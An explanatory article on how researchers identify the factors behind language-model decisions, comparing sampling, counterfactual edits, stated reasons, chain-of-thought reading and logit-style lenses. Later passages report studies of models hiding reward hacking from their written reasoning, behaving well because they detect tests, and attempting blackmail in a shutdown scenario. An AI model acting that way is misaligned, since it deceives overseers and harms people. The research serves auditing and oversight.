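# Finding the factors behind a language model's decisions: reading activations compared with sampling outputs

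## What a decision factor is and where it can be looked for

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. If the text is a loan application, a résumé or a description of a car, followed by a yes-or-no question, the continuation is a decision. The decision depends on some features of the case and not on others, and the model's explanation of which ones mattered can be missing or wrong. Researchers look for these factors with black-box and white-box methods. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. They collect the model's answers on chosen cases (sampling) and may also prompt it to explain them. White-box methods also use the numbers that the network computes between the question and the answer. Those numbers determine the answer, so they must contain the factors behind it in some form. It has been hard to extract the factors in a form that people can use and that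 improves on plain sampling.

### From a prompt to a yes or a no

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this stage in terms that later work has largely adopted. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position.

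Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions, and in models that generate text, only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP, a small neural network, processes each position separately.

The example below uses the smallest version of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. According to its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the model has 26 layers, activations of 2,304 numbers and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. A prompt of 60 tokens yields 1,560 activations, one for each layer and position, or about 3.6 million numbers. A white-box method has to pick some of these activations and translate them.

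Only the last step has an obvious translation. At the final token position the model takes the activation from the top layer, rescales it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, one score per token, and a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. In the notation of *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), with x for the final vector and U for the matrix, the logits are simply xU. For a yes-or-no question only two columns matter, u(yes) and u(no), and the logit difference is

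Δ = logit(yes) − logit(no) = x · (u(yes) − u(no))

If Δ is positive the answer is yes, and if it is negative the answer is no. (Gemma 2 also compresses its logits into the range from −30 to 30, but it uses an increasing function, so the sign of Δ stays the same.) So at the last step, the decision is the position of one vector along one direction. The formula doesn't show which words in the prompt moved the vector to that side.

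### A factor is what changes the answer

For *Pando*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model (trained it further on a narrow task) to recommend used cars and reject new ones. The model answered yes for a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, all-wheel drive, 17 miles per gallon, eight seats and a cloth interior, priced at $37,259. Only one of the ten fields in the prompt matters, but we can't tell which from the answer. The horsepower or the price would explain a yes just as well.

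A decision factor is a feature of the input that changes the model's decision when it changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. The car's condition is the decision factor here because replacing "used" with "new" turns the yes into a no, while replacing "white" with "black" leaves the yes unchanged. Zhong and colleagues apply this definition by drawing new values for one field 10,000 times while keeping the other nine as they were. They count the field as relevant if the output changes more than 1% of the time.

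The definition also limits where in the network the factor can be. In the benchmark's wording, the car's condition comes near the end of the sentence, just before the price, and the prompt ends with "Purchase Recommendation (yes/no):". Attention only carries information forwards, so no activation at the word "BMW" can contain the fact that the car is used. That information enters at the word that gives the condition and has to reach the final colon, where the model produces its answer.

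Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed is harder in language than in a table of fields, because any edit also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer on 14.1%. These results don't show that gender is a decision factor in this task, because paraphrasing changed almost as many answers. The same comparison did show a clear gender effect in another task, guessing people's occupations from short biographies, so a paraphrase baseline does not hide every real effect.

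Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose the rule were to recommend any car that is used or costs less than 40,000 dollars. The BMW meets both conditions, so changing either one alone doesn't change the recommendation, and the test misses both factors. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) raises this problem for components inside neural networks, where several parts often do the same job and removing one shows little. For features of the input, repeating the test on many cases is a fairly simple remedy. If a car costs 60,000 dollars, for example, the recommendation depends only on whether it is used.

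A decision factor is implicit when the model's written reasoning leaves it out or gives a different one. For example, in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) added one sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision. Its written reasoning did not cite religion in either version. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio was the same in both, but the model treated it as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion.

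Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as cited only if the reasoning uses it as a justification. Merely repeating it from the application does not count. They call a factor unstated if no more than 30% of the responses on flipped cases cite it, a limit that is a judgement call. The loan example also shows that a real factor can have a weak effect, since religion shifts only a few decisions in a hundred, while the car's condition settles nearly all of the car model's decisions. The car model's factor is implicit because the model gives no reason for its answer, even when Zhong and colleagues started its reply with "yes, because" and let it continue.

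### Present, used, decided

A tool that reads activations can find three easily confused things: information that is present in the activations, information that the model uses to reach its answer, and the answer itself, once the model has reached it.

A model's activations contain much more information than the model uses to make its decision. Zhong and colleagues split the activations for the BMW into components with short verbal labels. At layer 23, one of the highest-ranked car-related components was labeled "references to the BMW brand and its products". The label is correct, but the brand has no bearing on the decision. They note that an auditor (whoever receives the tool's output and has to name the rule) cannot tell whether a component is active because a field is in the prompt or because the field matters.

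*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network in which one unit encodes information but has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations, would recover i + j perfectly from the first unit, yet setting that unit to any other value would not change the output.

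Something similar happens in real models. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. A probe on BERT's activations was 85% accurate at identifying whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that information from the activations only changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.00% to 94.21%, so the model was not using it at that stage of the network. A probe could identify coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 92% accuracy, and erasing those cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy on a property had no significant correlation with how much erasing that property reduced word prediction accuracy.

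Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a closer match to the yes-or-no case on a larger Gemma 2 model, which had to answer "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. They trained a probe for truth and split its direction into many small components. Some of these also strongly influenced the logit difference between "True" and "False", and removing them flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the components on one half of the data and tested on the other, so a probe's components are a rough guide to what the model uses.

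The third thing, the decision already reached, also shows up in the model's activations for the BMW prompt. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. At the end of the prompt, at layer 12 of 26, the top-scoring word is already "yes", and "no" is not among the top four. This helps find when the model reaches its answer but not why, because "yes" would look the same whether the model had based its answer on the condition or the price.

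Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but their activations can contain information about the decision before that reasoning begins, and this information can affect what they do. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on activations from before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, to predict whether it would call an external tool. The probes scored above 90% AUROC for each of two models on each of two benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that a random case with a tool call ranks above a random case without one, so guessing scores 50%. Pushing the activations along the tool-call direction changed what the models did in up to 79% of cases, while the same push along an unrelated direction changed nothing.

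But a model may not have settled on an answer that can be read from its activations. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed activations during a written chain of reasoning, just before the model named a candidate that it would later reject. The probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. A careless reader could take this result as evidence that the model had decided on the wrong candidate. With a different model, task and probe, however, Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to read than the next candidate mentioned. The problem does not arise at the car model's last token, because the next word the model writes is its decision.

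### Scoring a guess against a known rule

No one knows the true factors behind an ordinary model's decisions, so no one can check whether a tool has found them. An explanation that sounds right ("it chose the BMW because of the horsepower") may only be what a person would expect. Researchers therefore fine-tune test models to have a known hidden rule, fact or bias. The rule has to be in the model's weights, because a tool could simply copy it from the prompt if it were written there.

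This setup gives up realism. The car model is small, its rule is simple, and the prompt names every possible factor. In a real loan file, the factor might be something like the formality of the writing, which is spread over the whole text. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure on easy cases like the car model is still informative, because a method that cannot find the rule there is unlikely to find it in a harder setting. Success is a less reliable guide to how a method will perform in harder settings.

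Their benchmark, which a later section covers, scores the auditor in two ways. One is held-out accuracy, the share of the model's decisions on unseen inputs that the auditor predicts correctly. For example, the auditor sees the model's answers on 10 of 100 cars, writes down a rule, and applies it to the other 90. If 81 of those predictions match the model's answers, held-out accuracy is 90%. The model answers yes about as often as no, so always guessing the same answer would be right about half the time.

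Field F1 asks only whether the auditor named the right fields. It combines precision, the share of named fields that are right, with recall, the share of right fields that the auditor named:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the true rule uses color, horsepower and drivetrain, and the auditor names color, drivetrain and price, then two of the three named fields are correct and two of the three true fields are named. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 67%. Leaving out price, the wrong guess, would raise precision to 1 and F1 to 80%. For the BMW's one-field rule, an auditor who listed all ten fields would have perfect recall but a precision of 10%, and so an F1 of only 18%.

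The two scores can differ because a rule includes cutoffs and values as well as fields. In one of the benchmark's test models, the rule used color, horsepower and drivetrain. The auditor named color and drivetrain, for an F1 of 80%, and predicted 75% of the held-out decisions. In another, the only factor was fuel economy, and the auditor's rule, yes at 32 miles per gallon or less, had an F1 of 100% but an accuracy of 97%. With three fields, the auditor has to recover up to seven splits, each with a cutoff or value, and ten examples may not be enough to place them even when it knows which fields matter.

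## What can be learned by sampling answers and asking for reasons

An auditor who cannot see a model's activations can collect its answers to random cases and guess the rule behind them, change one detail of a case and see whether the answer changes, or ask the model for its reasons. The first two methods rely only on what the model does. A stated reason can carry far more information per query, but it can be false. A white-box tool is worth the extra effort only if it provides information that these three methods don't.

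### Guessing the rule from random cases

Suppose each of the ten fields in the car example has two possible values, so there are 1,024 possible cars. The auditor sees the model's answers on ten of them, drawn at random, and looks for a rule that fits all ten answers, but wrong rules may fit them too.

We can estimate how many. A rule over d fields has to give a yes or a no for each of the 2^d combinations of their values, so there are 2^(2^d) ways to fill in the answers. There are also several ways to choose which d of the ten fields the rule uses, written C(10, d):

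number of rules = C(10, d) × 2^(2^d)

For three fields this gives 120 × 256 = 30,720 rules. If a wrong rule has an independent 1/2 chance of matching the model on each sample, it has a 1/1,024 chance of matching on all ten, so about 30 wrong rules would fit all ten samples.

| Fields in the rule | Possible rules | Wrong rules that fit all ten samples | The same, if the auditor knows the right fields |
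|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 720 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 30,720 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 13.8 million | 13,400 | 64 |

Ten samples are usually enough to identify a rule that uses one field, and are borderline for a rule that uses two. With three fields, about 30 rules fit the samples equally well, and a tool that only identified the right three fields would rule out nearly all of them. With four fields, 64 rules would remain even if the tool identified the right fields.

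The count simplifies in several ways. The one-field figure leaves out rules that always give the same answer. The larger figures include rules that ignore some of their fields, but without those the totals are still 450, 26,160 and 13.6 million. Real fields such as price need a cutoff, which adds many more rules. The coin-toss assumption matters most, because some wrong rules are nearly right. A rule that differs from the true one on a single combination out of eight matches a given sample 7/8 of the time and all ten samples 26% of the time. Accounting for such rules raises the last column from 0.25 to about 4 at three fields, and from 64 to about 440 at four.

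Near misses reduce prediction accuracy less than you might expect from how many there are. If an auditor knew the right three fields, copied the answers for the combinations of values that appeared in the ten samples, and guessed on the rest, they would predict about 87% of new decisions correctly. With four fields, they would predict about 74% correctly, because ten samples miss about half of the sixteen combinations.

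Zhong and colleagues also deliberately chose a low budget of ten samples, and the advantage of their best white-box method shrinks as the budget grows. In the idealised count, each further sample halves the number of survivors, so fourteen more would bring the 13,400 below one. Ten random answers are a reasonable baseline for an auditor with very limited access, but not for one who can query the model many more times.

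### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor who can choose the cases does much better. Starting from the BMW, the auditor can change one field at a time and find, in ten more queries, every field that on its own can change the answer for that car. If there are three such fields, and no other field matters for other cars, at most eight queries are needed to determine the whole rule. Zhong and colleagues give auditors only random cases in their benchmark, and they name choosing the queries as a natural next step. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether white-box tools beat an auditor who runs experiments.

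Changing one attribute at a time can miss factors that work together. Suppose the model recommends a car only if it is used, white and all-wheel drive. The BMW meets all three conditions, so changing any of them turns the yes into a no, and the auditor finds all three. But if the auditor starts from a new black car with front-wheel drive, no single change makes a difference. From a random starting car, the auditor can detect a given condition only if the car meets the other two, which happens one time in four. Ten random starts, or 110 queries, would still miss a given condition about 6% of the time, or about 26% of the time if there were four conditions. The auditor needs far fewer queries if they first find a car that the model accepts, which takes about eight random tries here, and then vary that one.

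Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise earlier tests because most of them vary a single concept at a time and so cannot show how concepts interact. They instead compare real records that differ in up to two features. Using real records also avoids editing cases, which can make them incoherent. When they applied an earlier editing method to breast cancer records, it produced records with medically inconsistent details.

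When the input isn't a table of fields, someone first has to decide what to change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) automates this step for ordinary conversations. A language model reads 30 responses to the same prompt and flags an odd behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, in each of which it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min), and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the investigating model renamed the two parameters to a and b, which doesn't affect the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

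That takes little compute, but it works best for strong, clean effects. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour only if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. They filter out edits that alter several things at once, as well as unstable behaviour, such as a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after any small rewording. With 30 responses to each version, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, so an effect of a few points would be indistinguishable from noise.

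Detecting weak factors takes far more queries. Arcuschin and colleagues used 2,500 loan applications to find that religion changed approval rates by 3.7 percentage points. They wrote two versions of each application, one that strengthened the suspected factor and one that removed it, and counted only the pairs where the decision differed. If the factor has no effect, the decision should change about equally often in each direction, and McNemar's test measures how unlikely the observed imbalance would be in that case. Because they tested many factors, they divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors, which requires an even larger sample. They saved about a third of the queries by dropping unpromising factors early and stopping when the evidence was already strong.

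This test measures net effects. If Spanish fluency changed a hundred decisions to acceptances and a hundred others to rejections, depending on the job, the changes would cancel out and the test would show no effect. It did show a net effect for one model, QwQ-32B, whose acceptance rate was 4.0 percentage points higher when résumés showed better Spanish. Earlier manual studies of the same task had not tested for this effect.

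An auditor also cannot vary a factor that nobody has thought of. In Arcuschin and colleagues' method, a language model proposes candidate factors after reading 30 of the inputs, without seeing any of the decisions. The method found some unexpected factors, including the formality of the writing, but different runs proposed different lists, and some factors that mattered for one model never came up for another. People often argue that white-box tools should help here by suggesting factors that no one would guess. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool that describes activations in words had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. Each time, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether such tools help, but they are a reason to compare any such tool with a strong model that simply brainstorms.

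### Asking the model why

The most direct approach is to ask the model for its reason after it answers. Prefill is a variant in which the auditor writes the first words of the reply, such as "yes, because", and lets the model continue. This fixes the answer, so the model only has to supply the reason. Zhong and colleagues let their models write ten more tokens. Models trained only on answers mostly produced a made-up reason or nothing useful, while others also trained on correct reasons named the right fields and cutoffs. Prefill's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how the model was trained, which the auditor usually doesn't know.

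A model's stated reason should be tested by more than how plausible it sounds. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed checking whether the reason helps people predict the model's other answers. If a model says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The paper found that models' answers often did not match such expectations, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions.

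Mayne and colleagues ran a version of this test on 18 more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with yes-or-no style decisions close to the ones here: whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, and so on. A second model sees one case and the first model's answer, and predicts the first model's answer on a similar case. It does this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

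gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

This is good evidence that stated reasons are useful, but weaker evidence that models can accurately report their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues also swapped in explanations from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, and these worked almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the other model's, the largest difference of any family. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. The model's own explanations consistently added another 2 to 4 points across all five families.

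Some explanations also failed badly, which the average does not show. Between 5% and 15% led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. This principle is easy to apply and implies the same choice with the genders swapped, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve. Moral dilemmas had the lowest gain of the seven datasets, at 6%, and diabetes diagnosis the highest, at 43%.

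Models can sometimes report factors that no outsider could guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. One was always choosing between condos, another between refrigerators, and so on. Each customer had five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height, and picked the option with the higher weighted sum:

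score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

The models saw 50 choices per customer but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights each model was actually using from a new set of its choices. In separate conversations, where the model could not see those choices, they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute.

The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were about 0.10 and zero, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Further training on correct reports for half of the customers raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

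Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to prefer high ceilings may also train it to describe itself as preferring them, and in other settings its description might not match its choices. Karvonen and colleagues tested for self-knowledge more strictly. They trained each of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a given edit would change its own behaviour or the other model's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. Training made the models much better at the task, but only about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation from the outside. Any advantage from self-knowledge is small so far, and an auditor could get most of the value of a stated reason by asking a strong outside model to explain the answer.

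### Reading the reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read this reasoning to look for factors behind the answer. Unlike a reason given afterwards, it can affect the answer. To check whether the reasoning reports what influenced the answer, researchers usually add a known factor. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

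Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young builds on an earlier test by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), which found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's test, the rate also depended on the type of hint, and models acknowledged just 53.9% of the hints that exploit their tendency to agree with the user. How a model was trained predicted the rate better than its size did.

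These percentages are not precise. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. An auditor who reads only the final answers will also miss most acknowledgements of the hint. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

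The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary benchmark questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, with a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but not perfectly.

One cause may be that the model has already settled on an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks, replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis and letting the model finish. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed, so most answers did not depend on the reasoning. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, where 52% changed. When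 the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning, the text can still be accurate, but it need not contain the real factor. The text can also override an answer that didn't depend on it, since inserting reasoning with a deliberate mistake changed more than half of the answers on one task for every model.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, separate from any released model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The run gave the model chances to hack its reward, meaning to score well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% while words about them in its reasoning fell by 61%, so an auditor reading only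 the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

In all of these studies, researchers could catch a false reason by removing the suspected factor and sampling again. Some factors cannot be removed cleanly. For example, a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, without mentioning this in its output, and any edit that makes the test look more real also changes much else in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues argue that white-box tools are most valuable in such cases. But nobody can check the tools' results in these cases, so researchers first have to establish the tools' accuracy on factors that sampling can confirm.

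## Reading activations as words: the logit lens and its successors

The simplest white-box tools turn an activation into a ranked list of words. The first, the logit lens, comes from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, and most later versions change a single step of it. These tools work best when the hidden item is a single word that the model is about to use, which is usually not true of a decision factor.

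### The model's last step, applied early

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation x from an earlier layer. With U for the unembedding matrix, the formula is:

lens(x) = softmax(norm(x) · U)

Here "norm" is the model's own rescaling step. Nobody has to train anything or label any examples.

This can work because the final activation is x plus everything the later layers add, so the lens shows what the model would output if those layers added nothing. Near the top of the network, the remaining layers add little, and the lens mostly matches the real output.

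At early layers the lists often look like noise, because later layers haven't yet added most of the final vector. Early layers also don't have to store information along the directions that U reads. They can store "this text is about a car" in any direction that later layers can use.

In the middle layers, common words often rank above informative ones. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gave the text "The hot dog was" to Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft. At one of these layers, the top three tokens were "not", "made" and "more", the same as for "The cold dog was", even though the model clearly treats the two texts differently.

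### The lens on the car example

Zhong and colleagues applied the logit lens at the final colon of the car prompt. For the used BMW, the top tokens are punctuation until about layer 12, where "yes" moves to the top. No layer's list singles out the car's condition. The auditor received the top 50 tokens from every layer, or 1,300 entries per car, but these did not indicate the right field.

The condition must affect the activation at the colon, but it need not be represented there as the word "used". The model may compute at an earlier position that the condition favours a yes, and attention can then carry just that conclusion forward. At the colon, the conclusion adds to the score for "yes", as does anything else that favours that answer. The lens shows only the total score, so an auditor can't use it to separate the condition's contribution from the others.

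Zhong and colleagues also tried listing the scores of field names such as "brand" and "price" at each layer. The scores depended mostly on the field name itself, and hardly at all on whether the rule used that field.

The logit lens can also mislead about when the model reaches its answer, because a "yes" in the middle layers may not last. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added a vector for a concept to the activations of two large open models, then asked each model whether it detected an injected thought. In trials where the model answered no, the lens still showed a higher ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers than without the injection, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, before late layers lowered it again.

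### Translating an activation before reading it

If early layers store information in different directions from the top layer, an obvious fix is to translate the activation first. The logit lens and its two main successors all fit one formula, with a translation step T:

lens(x) = softmax(norm(T(x)) · U)

| Lens | T(x) | Where the translation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | x | No translation |
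| Tuned lens | Ax + b | Training A and b at each layer to reproduce the model's final output |
| Jacobian lens | Jx | Averaging how the final activation responds to small changes in x |

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. Each layer gets its own matrix A and vector b, and training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the lens's probabilities Q are from the model's final probabilities P:

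KL = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

Fitting A and b needs no labels, because the target is the model's own output, but it involves many parameters, about 5.3 million per layer for the small Gemma 2 model. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced this number by restricting how A could differ from "no translation", and could then fit 482 lenses to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the parts of a model where a behaviour is most visible through a lens are not always the parts where intervening changes it most.

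The training target causes a more basic problem for anyone looking for reasons, because a lens trained to predict the output will show it as early as it can. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that the model answers with "red" after working out that the planet is Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" only lower down the list. In roughly the first third of the layers, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from b, which is the same for every input. On the car prompt, a tuned lens might show "yes" a few layers sooner, which would not help the auditor.

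Another variant compares activations with the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, instead of with its output scores. Zhong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between later activations and the embeddings of the prompt's tokens to see which input words an activation still resembles. This could in principle point to "used", but an activation can resemble a word that has no effect on the answer, and the similarities did not help their auditor. Tuomi got only noise from reading Phi-2's activations through the input embeddings.

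### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed at Anthropic, starts from a causal question: if we changed this activation slightly, which words would become more likely, now or later in the text? For a single text, the answer comes from a table of derivatives called the Jacobian. It has an entry for every pair of a number in x and a number in the final activation, and each entry gives the rate at which one changes with the other. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of an earlier position t and the same or a later position t′:

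J = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂x(t)

An activation's effect in a single text depends on what the model is doing there. Averaging across many contexts removes most of this dependence and leaves the words the activation tends to make more likely, including words the model won't write in the current text. Once J is computed, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual final step.

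Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts where the model has to work out a known word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found the word most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and large on others, such as prompts in other languages and planned rhymes. The tuned lens came last overall. When they scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the tuned lens was best and the Jacobian lens was worst for most of the network. A lens that predicts the answer well therefore doesn't necessarily reveal the steps before it.

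### Whether the words on the list do anything

A word on the list could be present in the activation without the model using it, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing the word changed the answer. Each word has a direction in the activation, and they swapped the amounts of two words' directions while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fit the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

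One of their examples is close to a yes-or-no decision. The model sees a history of choices between A and B, reads that the last outcome made it happy or sad, and answers with one letter. Before the answer, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and exchanging these reversed the choice in both directions. The lens reveals more than the answer here, since "switch" is an intermediate step toward "B". But the factor behind the decision is the reported mood, and an auditor would have to vary the prompt to link it to "switch".

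The same swap can work for many questions at once. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. The swap was less reliable for other kinds of word. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with numbers, and in 76 of 192 trials overall. It failed mostly where the original word was already weak in the activation. The result for numbers suggests that the swap would work poorly on decision rules with cutoffs, such as a price below $40,000.

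These word directions make up a small part of an activation but have a large effect on this kind of reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of 25 word directions and a remainder. The word part typically held 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they stopped it from altering the word directions at later layers.

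### Decisions that bypass the words

Other tasks barely use these directions. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the lens showed "Spanish", which Gurnee and colleagues swapped for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The word was on the lens's list both times, but it affected the output only when the model had to name an author.

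The lens can also miss a factor that the model uses, so an auditor can't rule out a factor just because it doesn't appear there. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines has to keep track of how many characters are on the current line. In one test, the model broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked the model for the character count directly, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions.

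Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model still did almost as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting an answer from a passage.

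A quick yes-or-no decision may be one of the tasks that bypass the words. Zhong and colleagues trained each of their car models on 100,000 examples, and the models answer immediately, so they could easily have learned the rule as a direct path from the field to the answer. The researchers did not test the Jacobian lens, so this is a guess, but the results on classification give little reason to expect the lens to find the car's condition.

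These lenses are more likely to reveal factors that the model infers for itself and that have an ordinary name. One such factor is whether the model has noticed that it is being tested, which an auditor can't cleanly vary by editing the prompt. In one standard test, the model reads company emails, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and finds material it could use for blackmail. The Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs.

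This suggests that noticing the test was a minor reason for the good behaviour, since the model still declined in 93% of runs. The study compared the altered model with the original, not with one missing 28 unrelated directions, so general disruption could explain part of the change.

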